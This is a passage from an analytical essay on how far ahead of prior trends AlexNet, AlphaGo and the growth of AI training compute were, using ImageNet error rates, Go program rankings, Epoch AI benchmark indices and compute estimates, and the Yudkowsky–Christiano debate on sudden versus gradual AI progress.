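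Big yearly improvements by a single team were not rare. A University of Tokyo group cut its error from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012. The last drop, of 9.8 points, was slightly larger than AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement on the previous winner. But AlexNet lowered the record, while the Tokyo group was catching up with methods that other teams already had.

The older methods made no measured progress on ImageNet in 2012, when the Tokyo group came second with a slightly higher error than the previous year's winner. Including that year in their trend lowers their average improvement from 2.4 points a year to 1.2, which puts AlexNet about eight years ahead on the raw scale, ten on the logarithmic and 13 on the reciprocal. This calculation estimates how long the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet, which is a reasonable question, and it is the best way to get a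 figure of ten years from the ImageNet record. But it depends on one disappointing year, when the organisers had again changed some of the categories. The record supports a lead of several years but is too short to rule out ten.

### A jump or a faster trend?

AlexNet could have been a single jump, after which progress returned to its old pace, or the start of a lasting increase in pace. The results from 2013 onwards help to tell these apart, because the lead over the old trend would stay the same size after a single jump but keep growing if the pace had increased. The 2013 and 2014 results come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 result from *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

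| Year | Lowest error | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the previous year's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

In percentage points, AlexNet's reduction in error in 2012 is about twice as large as any other year's, which looks like a jump followed by a somewhat faster trend. As a share of the remaining error, it is smaller than the reductions of 2014 and 2015. On that scale, progress sped up in 2012 and stayed fast for at least three more years, with no jump beyond the new pace. The error halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2015, compared with about every eight years at the 2010–2011 rate.

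The second reading seems to me a better basis for planning than the first, because error rates cannot keep falling by a fixed number of points.

 

On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet was four years ahead of the old trend in 2012. By 2015 the winning entry was 18 years ahead, because at the 2010–2011 rate the error would not have fallen to 3.57% until about 2033. The 2015 lead was five years on the raw scale and 69 on the reciprocal scale. The 69-year figure is not credible, because it comes from extending a trend that far from two data points. Still, the lead grew after 2012 on every scale. On the logarithmic and reciprocal scales, most of the 2015 lead came from the sustained pace of progress after AlexNet, while on the raw scale AlexNet accounts for slightly more than half of it.

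Greater effort may explain part of the faster pace. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in the 2013 contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Nearly all of them used deep networks by then. We cannot tell from the error rates alone how much of the improvement came from a better method and how much came from many more people working on it.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) compares programs with people. Five untrained people had a median error of 19%, and the better of two people who had practised on hundreds of photographs had an error of 5.1%. Programs passed the untrained level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015. AI Impacts contrasts those three years with the more than 14 years that programs took to reach the untrained level, but the 14-year figure is weaker evidence because it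 starts from LeCun's 1998 network, which read handwriting and never attempted anything like ImageNet.

Some AI developers rely on the distinction between jumps and growth rates when they plan for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind, assumes that general capability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. It does not assume a limit on how fast capability can grow per year. By that standard, AlexNet's lead over past years' scores would count as a jump only if its inputs had not grown to match, and the contest results do not record those inputs.

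### Speech recognition and chess

If deep learning caused the change in image recognition, other fields that adopted it should show something similar. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* presents charts in which accuracy at detecting objects in images starts to rise in 2012 or 2013 "after years of nothing", and speech recognition follows. The charts fit a break in the growth rate, but the post gives no figures for speech, so they can't be used to estimate how many years early the progress came. It is also a little odd that speech recognition improved later, since speech laboratories were already moving to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

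Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings gives their expected scores against each other. Unlike an error rate, an Elo rating has no natural limit, so progress need not slow just because programs approach a perfect score. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked at the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of more than ten years' progress.

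This shows that a field of AI can advance for more than three decades without a ten-year jump in its main measure. AlexNet's lead of three to six years would also have fallen below the ten-year threshold, so this doesn't show that progress was smoother in chess than in image recognition. Computer Go, where the claim of a ten-year jump is better known, has its own ratings record.

### How common large jumps are

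The chess and ImageNet cases are part of a wider AI Impacts study of 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length, explosives and the speed of transatlantic travel. The study found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, spread across 20 of the trends. In most cases, the past trend was too unclear for the jump to be surprising. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the only ten events that caused a robust jump of more than a century's progress in at least one metric.

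| Event | What jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic |
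| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature for conducting without resistance |

Twelve of the 38 trends, about a third, contained at least one robust jump of this size. The share should be lower among trends picked at random, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. It selected them after collecting around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, which it gathered by asking friends and the public, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound for technologies in general. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts examined some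 trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in them.

Several of the cases raise the same difficulties as AlexNet. The *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was around 400 years ahead of trend if ship size had been growing by a steady percentage. But warships, which Grace used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing at an accelerating rate. If that was the real trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The choice of curve matters far more here than for AlexNet, even though the record is centuries long.

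A new method can improve for years before it affects a record, as aircraft did. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was fast enough to have been about six years ahead of ocean liners if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and when one crossed in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped because aircraft could now fly far enough, after 16 years of steadier improvement that had not affected the record. Something similar may have happened with deep networks, which were winning smaller contests in 2010 and 2011 while nobody entered one in ImageNet.

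A jump can also be the first sign of a faster trend. The Pyramid of Djoser began a run of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century. The highest temperature at which superconductors worked rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic ones were discovered and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Judged by its falling error rate, ImageNet looks more like these cases than like the *Great Eastern*, which no ship surpassed for about forty years.

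The size of a jump also doesn't show whether someone brought it forward. Grace suggests that the businessman Cyrus Field may have advanced fast transatlantic communication by years, because he led all five attempts to lay a cable and kept raising money after the early failures. Without him the cable might have come later, but it would still have been far faster than a ship, so the jump would have been about as large. An important invention also need not produce a jump. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived.

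### Looking for a break in recent AI progress

Researchers now have far more data on AI performance and can test for a change in pace instead of judging it by eye. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the language model GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies such a test to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025.

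Epoch AI kept only the 17 models that had set a new record and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a break date. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose 8 April 2024, which brought the lines closest to the points. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, almost twice as fast.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard measures that penalise each extra parameter. Both measures favoured two lines, the first by odds of about 13 to 1 and the second by about 6 to 1. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the records, two lines scored better 90% of the time on the first measure and about 80% on the second.

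There is therefore fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but its date and size are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new rate could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. Since 17 records leave the date uncertain by 17 months, two early ImageNet results should be expected to establish little. Epoch AI also did not test the two lines against smooth exponential growth, so the change may have been gradual. The "twice as fast" figure depends on the index, just as the ImageNet result depends on whether one uses raw errors or their logarithms.

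By December 2025, 20 months after the estimated break, the record was about 12 points above the old line. The years-ahead formula divides this gap by the old rate of 8.3 points a year, which gives a lead of about 1.4 years. Even with the rate nearly doubled, a ten-year lead would take almost 12 years to build up if both rates held.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. For all three, the best description used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for other models. Reasoning models showed a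 one-time jump and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a programming test that allows few attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the change may not extend to other kinds of work.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for the others. It is less clear whether reasoning caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the start of the faster trend in METR's measure to February or March 2024. The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, and several models without reasoning already lie on the faster trend.

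## The case of Go

AlphaGo is probably the AI system most often described as a decade early. The claim is easier to check for Go than for image recognition, because people had made dated forecasts and programs had been playing ranked games for years. The ten-year figure comes mainly from one programmer's guess in a magazine interview. AlphaGo arrived more than eight years before the date he guessed, but only about three to five years ahead of the long-run trend in the strength of Go programs.

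### Where the ten years came from

In 2014 the writer Alan Levinovitz visited a computer Go tournament in Tokyo for *The Mystery of Go*, published in *Wired* that year. Programs at that time played professionals only with a handicap, usually four free stones at the start of the game. Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a program would beat a professional without a handicap. Coulom answered, "I think maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions.

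Levinovitz thought that even ten years might be too optimistic. He pointed out that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had made a similar forecast in 2007. Hsu was predicting a program of world-champion level, and his timing was about right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later. But he expected Monte Carlo techniques, which use random simulated games, to play no significant part, and AlphaGo relied on them.

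Other people stated Coulom's guess more firmly when they repeated it. Big Think, reporting on the *Wired* article, wrote that "experts" expected computers to need at least ten more years. DeepMind's own paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), cites three works for its statement that people had thought beating a professional was at least a decade away. One is the *Wired* article, and the other two date from 2000 and 2002. Anyone who thought in 2002 that the feat was at least a decade away was right, because it took 13 years.

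The announcement in January 2016 prompted more statements of the same kind. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected it in the next decade. Rossi and Krakovna may well have been right about their colleagues, but they were recalling opinions after the event. DeepMind's paper also applied the ten years to the first win against any professional, over the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but Hassabis now applies them to the win over Lee Sedol, a much stronger player.

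Brundage knew of no systematic poll of experts on computer Go, but he found several people who had been more optimistic than Coulom. In 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. At a meeting around the same time, specialists in game-playing AI agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage himself had said publicly, before the result came out, that Coulom was too pessimistic. Brundage was looking for people who disagreed with the ten-year figure, so his examples are no more representative than Coulom is, but they do show that there was no consensus.

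The press had once predicted a longer wait than any of them. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a passage saying that the *New York Times* wrote in 1997, just after Deep Blue's victory at chess, that Go might take computers a hundred years or longer.

None of these opinions bears on Yudkowsky's claim, which was about the trend. Testing that claim requires a record of how strong the programs were and some idea of how they worked.

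### Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. Chess programs of the time looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula based on things like which pieces each side had left. Nobody had found a good formula for Go, where it is often unclear until late in the game which stones will survive.

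In 2006 Coulom introduced a method he called Monte Carlo tree search, which does without such a formula. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It follows the tree downwards, preferring moves that have done well so far but sometimes trying ones it has tried less. When it reaches a position it has not yet explored, it finishes the game with fast, partly random moves for both sides, a step known as a rollout. It then adds the result to the record of every move along the path and starts again from the current position. If Black wins 700 of 1,000 rollouts from some position, the position is probably good for Black, even though the play in each rollout is poor. After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

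Later programs improved on this by using expert games to learn which moves were worth trying. Their models were simple and added up the scores of features people had designed. By 2015 all the strongest programs worked roughly this way.

### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of deep neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other research groups. DeepMind then had a second version play against earlier copies of itself and adjusted its weights to win more games. The second version won more than 80% of its games against the original.

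A value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained one on complete human games, but the network memorised the outcomes, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. So the team generated 30 million new games by self-play and trained it on only one position from each.

During the search, the policy network decides which moves are worth examining. At each step AlphaGo chooses the move with the highest value of

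average result so far + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

P is the probability that the policy network gave to the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose one move has a probability of 0.4 and nine previous tries, and another has a probability of 0.1 and none. Their bonuses are in the ratio 0.04 to 0.1, so the search will try the second move unless the first has given clearly better results. When AlphaGo reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate and the result of one rollout.

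Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing parts and having the resulting versions play one another. They rated the versions on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and equals roughly one amateur rank. All the versions below ran on the same machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with rollouts, neither network | 1,457 |
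| Policy network without search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts and policy network | 2,416 |
| Search with rollouts and both networks | 2,890 |

Crazy Stone, an existing program, was rated 1,929 in the same tests. Without its networks, AlphaGo would have been about two ranks weaker than Crazy Stone, so its lead cannot have come from a better tree search. The networks added more than 1,400 points, or about six ranks.

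### The strength of Go programs from 2006 to 2016

Amateur ranks in Go count down from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan. A difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale that starts above almost all amateurs. Most of the ranks below come from KGS, an online server where programs play against people.

| Date | Program | Rank or result | Elo in DeepMind's tests |
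|---|---|---|---|
| Methods from before 2006 | GnuGo | 5 kyu | 431 |
| 2011 | Zen | 5 dan | |
| 2012 | Zen | Beats a top professional with four handicap stones | |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Beats a former Japanese champion with four handicap stones | |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Loses an even match to a strong amateur but wins one game | |
| 2015 | Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 1,929 |
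| October 2015 | AlphaGo on one machine | | 2,890 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo on many machines | Beats Fan Hui 5–0 | 3,140 |
| November 2015 | darkforest (Facebook) | 1–2 dan | |
| January 2016 | darkfmcts3 (Facebook) | 5 dan | |
| January 2016 | Zen19X | Briefly 7 dan | |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | |

Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6 dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone in 2014. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, no stronger player had ever agreed to a serious match against a program on even terms. Google's January 2016 announcement, *AlphaGo*, described computers as playing only as well as amateurs. This was true, but it made the earlier programs sound weaker than they were, because a 6 dan player is better than the great majority of people who play Go.

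Go programs needed four handicap stones against professionals in 2014, as they had in 2012, so Coulom's guess of ten years was not foolish.

Programs other than AlphaGo also used deep learning. Facebook's darkforest was a neural network that chose moves without search. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* describes a stronger successor that combined such a network with search and beat Pachi, one of the best search-based programs, in more than 95% of games. By January 2016 the version called darkfmcts3 had a solid 5 dan ranking, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. Zen19X's improvement also reportedly came from neural networks. Brundage concludes that deep learning was already bringing rapid progress to computer Go before DeepMind announced its result.

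### How far ahead of trend?

In its 2015 tests, AlphaGo on one machine was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone, or 4.2 ranks. The version that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, or 5.3 ranks. Handicap games give a rough check on the conversion from points to ranks. DeepMind gave Crazy Stone four stones, which amounted to three free moves under the test's rules, and AlphaGo on one machine still won 77% of the games. Three free moves are worth about three ranks and a 77% score almost one more, which also suggests a gap of about four ranks.

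To turn ranks into years we need a past rate of progress, as with the ImageNet scores. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses a chart from her 2013 study *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* to conclude that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The early part of the chart relies on informed guesses, because programs had no ratings and few entered human tournaments. Programs covered the 35 ranks from 30 kyu to 6 dan in at most about 28 years after 1987, which gives 1.25 ranks a year. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because the programs of 1987 had already passed the beginner stage. At 1 to 1.25 ranks a year, AlphaGo was three to five years ahead of the long-run trend.

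Using only the most recent years gives a very different answer. Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, and the best programs had reached 6 dan by 2015. At that rate of one rank in four years, AlphaGo's lead comes to 17 years when running on one machine and 21 when running on many. This estimate is fragile because a whole rank is a coarse unit for measuring four years of slow progress. If the best program had only just reached 5 dan in 2011 and was close to 7 dan in 2015, it had gained almost two ranks, and the lead falls to between 8 and 11 years.

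Yudkowsky's figure of at least a decade is therefore defensible only if we take the slow years just before AlphaGo as the trend. For AlphaGo to be ten years ahead, programs must have been improving by no more than about half a rank a year, which is less than half the long-run rate. His claim also doesn't account for the rapid progress other programs made in late 2015 and early 2016.

The one forecast based on a trend came close to the actual date. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and estimated that they would overtake the best humans in 2015. By Brundage's count, AlphaGo did so one year later than forecast. It was two years later if we follow Grace, who dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie. Brundage admits that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation in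 2015, after the slowdown, but doubts that he would have put it ten years away.

### How much was hardware?

Brundage argues that better methods explain only part of AlphaGo's lead, because DeepMind also used far more computing power than anyone else had. Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors (CPUs) and no GPUs. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on a range of hardware, and the table compares the results with Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929.

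| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 3.5 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 5.4 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was about one rank better than Crazy Stone, roughly a year of progress at the long-run rate, and it might not have beaten the January 2016 version of Zen19X. With 280 GPUs, it was more than five ranks better than Crazy Stone. Brundage suggests from this contrast that the improvement on equal hardware was probably real but much smaller than the headline result. He would prefer to track programs with little computing power separately from those with a great deal, and he thinks comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two.

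The middle rows of the table weaken his argument. Adding a second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, more than half of the difference between the smallest and largest versions. Going from eight GPUs to 280, and from 48 CPUs to 1,920, added only 278 points. A single GPU seems to have been a bottleneck, perhaps because the policy and value networks had to share it. A machine with two GPUs is still modest, and AlphaGo running on that machine was already three and a half ranks above its older rivals.

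Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, is further evidence that the hardware was not enough by itself. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine, and ranked 5 dan, below Crazy Stone. The comparison is imperfect, because that version had only eight CPUs and Brundage says its designers knew of easy ways to improve it. But if GPUs explained most of AlphaGo's strength, darkfmcts3 should have been much closer to AlphaGo in rank.

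Equal hardware is also hard to define, because the older programs could not exploit GPUs, and the ability to do so was part of what deep learning contributed. On the other hand, counting only the chips used during play leaves out training, which took DeepMind about four weeks on 50 GPUs. It also leaves out the data, and Brundage thinks the large collection of human games from KGS may have helped too.

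He also argues that the size of the jump depends partly on when someone makes a serious attempt, and that a long delay before that attempt makes the jump larger. The same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program on the hardware of ten or twenty years earlier. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, better hardware might have taken its program from amateur to superhuman level in one step.

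### Years ahead under each baseline

| Baseline | Date it gives | AlphaGo result | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 1997: a hundred years or longer | 2097 or later | Lee Sedol, 2016 | 81 or more |
| Hsu, 2007: about ten years | 2017 | Lee Sedol, 2016 | 1 |
| Yamashita, 2011: trend reaches the best humans in four years | 2015 | Lee Sedol, 2016 | 1 year late |
| Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years | 2024 | Fan Hui, 2015 | 8–9 |
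| Bowling, 2015: five years at most | 2020 at the latest | Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4 at most |
| Long-run trend in ranks | | Tests of 2015 | 3–5 |
| Trend in ranks, 2011–2015 | | Tests of 2015 | 8–21 |
| Long-run trend, AlphaGo with one GPU | | Tests of 2015 | About 1 |

The first five rows subtract one date from another, so they are only as vague as the forecasts. The last three are estimates that assume 230 Elo points equal one rank even at professional level, and that KGS ranks meant the same thing throughout the period. Nobody has published a careful trend line for computer Go that would settle the matter.

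### Whose trend should count?

None of these baselines accounts for how much effort went into each program, which was one of Brundage's reservations about the trend. DeepMind had between 15 and 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on darkforest, and individuals or small groups wrote most of the other programs. One reader of a May 2014 blog post that reprinted part of *The Mystery of Go* guessed that Go would take ten more years, but warned that this was hard to predict because the research budget was so small. Another reader asked whether anyone had tried combining deep networks with reinforcement learning, though he did not think it would produce the best program. DeepMind's approach was close to this.

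Yudkowsky returned to the question in a written debate with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about whether very powerful AI will arrive suddenly or after years of steadily more useful systems (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo as an example of suddenness. He argues that it contained only a small amount of innovation compared with earlier AI technology, but still broke the trend in Go performance. One can always find earlier systems with most of the same parts, he says, but they would not have formed a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

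Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky overestimates the jump. He would plot Elo ratings against time or against spending on research, and he guesses that the second graph would show the earlier pattern roughly continuing. To predict the result, one would need to know how progress depends on spending, to account for the change from a single programmer to a large team at DeepMind. He admits that he doesn't know the history in much detail and describes his view as more of a prediction about what the data would show. Yudkowsky replies that he has no strong opinion about that graph, and neither of them draws it.

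Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree more about what follows for future AI. Yudkowsky anticipates Christiano's argument that if Go progressed suddenly because DeepMind suddenly spent a lot on it, the same can't happen with general AI, because many companies will already be spending as much as they can afford. Christiano confirms that this is his view. He thinks it is easier to make fast progress on a problem that has received little money, and he expects the AI industry to invest so heavily that no single company could pull ahead as DeepMind did with Go. Yudkowsky doubts that the industry will develop that way.

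Chess offers a partial test of whether neglect explains the jump in Go. Programmers had worked hard on chess for decades, so if neglect is the explanation, progress in chess should have been smoother. Christiano suggests this test in the follow-up discussion by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, where he asks Yudkowsky to picture the graph of chess programs over time and say whether neural networks for judging positions make a noticeable jump in it. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess between 1984 and 2018, which fits the neglect explanation. But that record ends soon after neural networks began to beat the best conventional chess programs, and the long-run Go trend doesn't show a ten-year jump either.

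The Go trend is hard to adjust for effort in a testable way, because AlphaGo was the only Go program with a team of that size. If we use AlphaGo itself to estimate how much a large team helps, its lead over the adjusted trend will be zero by construction. An independent estimate would have to come from other fields, or from Go programs whose teams grew while their methods stayed the same.

The right baseline also depends on the purpose. A 2014 forecast of when a program would beat a professional should have allowed for the chance that a large company would try, and the experts who discussed a concerted effort by Google had evidently thought of it. A trend based on small teams' programs is more useful for estimating what would have happened if DeepMind had stayed out. Even then, it probably exaggerates DeepMind's effect, because small teams were also adopting deep learning. Zen19X, at 7 dan,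 was only about three ranks below AlphaGo on one machine. Small teams would have needed about three years to close that gap at their long-run rate, or less than one at the pace of darkforest's improvement. That pace was unlikely to last, since much of the improvement came from adding a search method that its rivals already had. A reasonable guess is that a program of AlphaGo's strength arrived one to three years earlier because of DeepMind.

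## Training compute and spending

DeepMind's heavy use of computing power for AlphaGo was part of a wider change. Around 2010, the computing power researchers used to train AI systems began to grow more than three times as fast as before. This is the clearest break in any record from the period. By about 2015, typical training compute was ten years ahead of its old trend. But a ten-year lead in computing produces much less than a ten-year lead in performance, and much of the money came in because deep learning was already working.

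### Estimating training compute

Sevilla and colleagues took their 123 systems mainly from published papers. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and improve on the best earlier systems. It also had to be notable, for example for having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. For systems from 2020 onwards, whose importance is harder to judge, they relied on their own opinion.

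When a paper didn't report its training compute, the team estimated it with two methods from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's *AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018). One method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the GPUs ran at a third of that speed, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations (FLOP).

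The other method counts the arithmetic in the network. AlexNet went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per photograph. Each step is two operations, and backpropagation roughly triples the work. The total is again close to 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Sevilla's team expects most of its estimates to be accurate within a factor of two. For systems from before 2012, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude, because old papers often leave out details of the computers used.

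Sevilla and colleagues estimated growth rates by fitting straight lines to the logarithm of compute. They repeated the fits on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two. The resulting 95% ranges for the doubling time were 17 to 29 months before 2010 and four to nine months afterwards. The ranges are far enough apart to leave little doubt that growth sped up, even though the earlier trend rests on only 19 systems spread over almost six decades. The doubling time also fell among systems that set a new record for compute, from about 20 months to about seven.

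The separate trend for very large systems, which begins with AlphaGo, is less certain. The researchers first picked these systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that would select them. The researchers say they are not confident that these systems form a distinct group.

### An earlier estimate and the latest one

Amodei and Hernandez analyzed 15 systems and found much faster growth, with the compute used in the largest training runs doubling every 3.4 months from 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. At the two-year doubling time that OpenAI later found for 1959 to 2012, it would have grown only sevenfold.

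The two analyses agree about those years. Sevilla and colleagues find a doubling time of 3.7 months in their own data for the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017. Their results differ because growth then slowed. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. At a 3.4-month doubling time, the increase would have been almost 600-fold. The faster rate therefore seems to describe a few very expensive projects better than the field as a whole.

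Even AlphaGo Zero's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI lists it as 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies. The difference may depend on whether one counts the games the program played against itself to produce training data. With the lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. But measuring from AlexNet to a Google translation system of September 2016 gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, so a trend drawn between two chosen systems isn't very reliable.

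More recent data support a doubling time of about half a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 to 4.7 a year in a data set of 428 notable models released since 2010. Its latest figure for the largest language models is fivefold growth a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months (*Trends in AI*, November 2026).

The growth rate has varied over time. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that growth in training compute among the ten largest models at any time slowed around 2018, to roughly fourfold a year. It also calculated that an analysis done in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest.

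### What the break means in years

The fitted rates can be converted into years ahead of the old trend. The calculation uses the rounded doubling times of 20 and six months:

years gained per calendar year = (20 ÷ 6) − 1 = 2.3

After the break, compute doubles twice a year. The same growth would have taken 40 months at the old rate, so each year puts the field 28 months further ahead of the old trend. It is ten years ahead after about 4.3 years and 23 years ahead after ten. The lead reached a decade in spring 2014 if the break came at the start of 2010, or in 2016 if it came at the start of 2012.

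This result is calculated from two fitted lines, so their uncertainty carries over to it. When each doubling time is varied separately across its 95% range, the lead takes from two and a half to eight years to reach a decade. At OpenAI's rates, it would take less than two years.

Training compute kept moving further ahead of trend, so its lead was exactly a decade at only one moment. When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in autumn 2012, the fitted lead was about six years if growth sped up in 2010, and less than two years if it sped up in 2012.

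Individual systems were much further ahead. The old trend reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP at the start of 2010. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷, about 2,350 times as much, or 11.2 doublings. The old doubling time was, more exactly, 21.3 months, so 11.2 doublings take almost 20 years. The old trend would have reached AlexNet's compute in late 2029, 17 years after AlexNet. The table repeats this calculation for later systems, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. The last column compares them with the old trend among record-setting systems only.

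| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Old trend reaches it | Years ahead | Years ahead of old record-setters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2029 | 17 | 15 |
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui match) | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2047 | 31 | 28 |
| AlphaGo (Lee Sedol match) | Early 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2051 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2064 | 44 | 39 |

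These leads are larger than the fitted ones because famous systems usually use more compute than the average system of their year. The last column is fairer because it compares record-breaking systems with the old trend among record-breakers, though that trend is based on only ten systems.

Systems varied widely in how far ahead of the old trend line they were. A vision network that the University of Montreal published in May 2010 was about one year ahead, while a language model from Johns Hopkins University four months later was almost 14 years ahead. For anyone who dates the change from that language model, AlexNet added only about three more years.

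Errors in the compute estimates matter less. An error of a factor of two moves a system's date by 1.8 years. Epoch AI grades its estimates by reliability, and a middle-grade estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, which could move the date by six years.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

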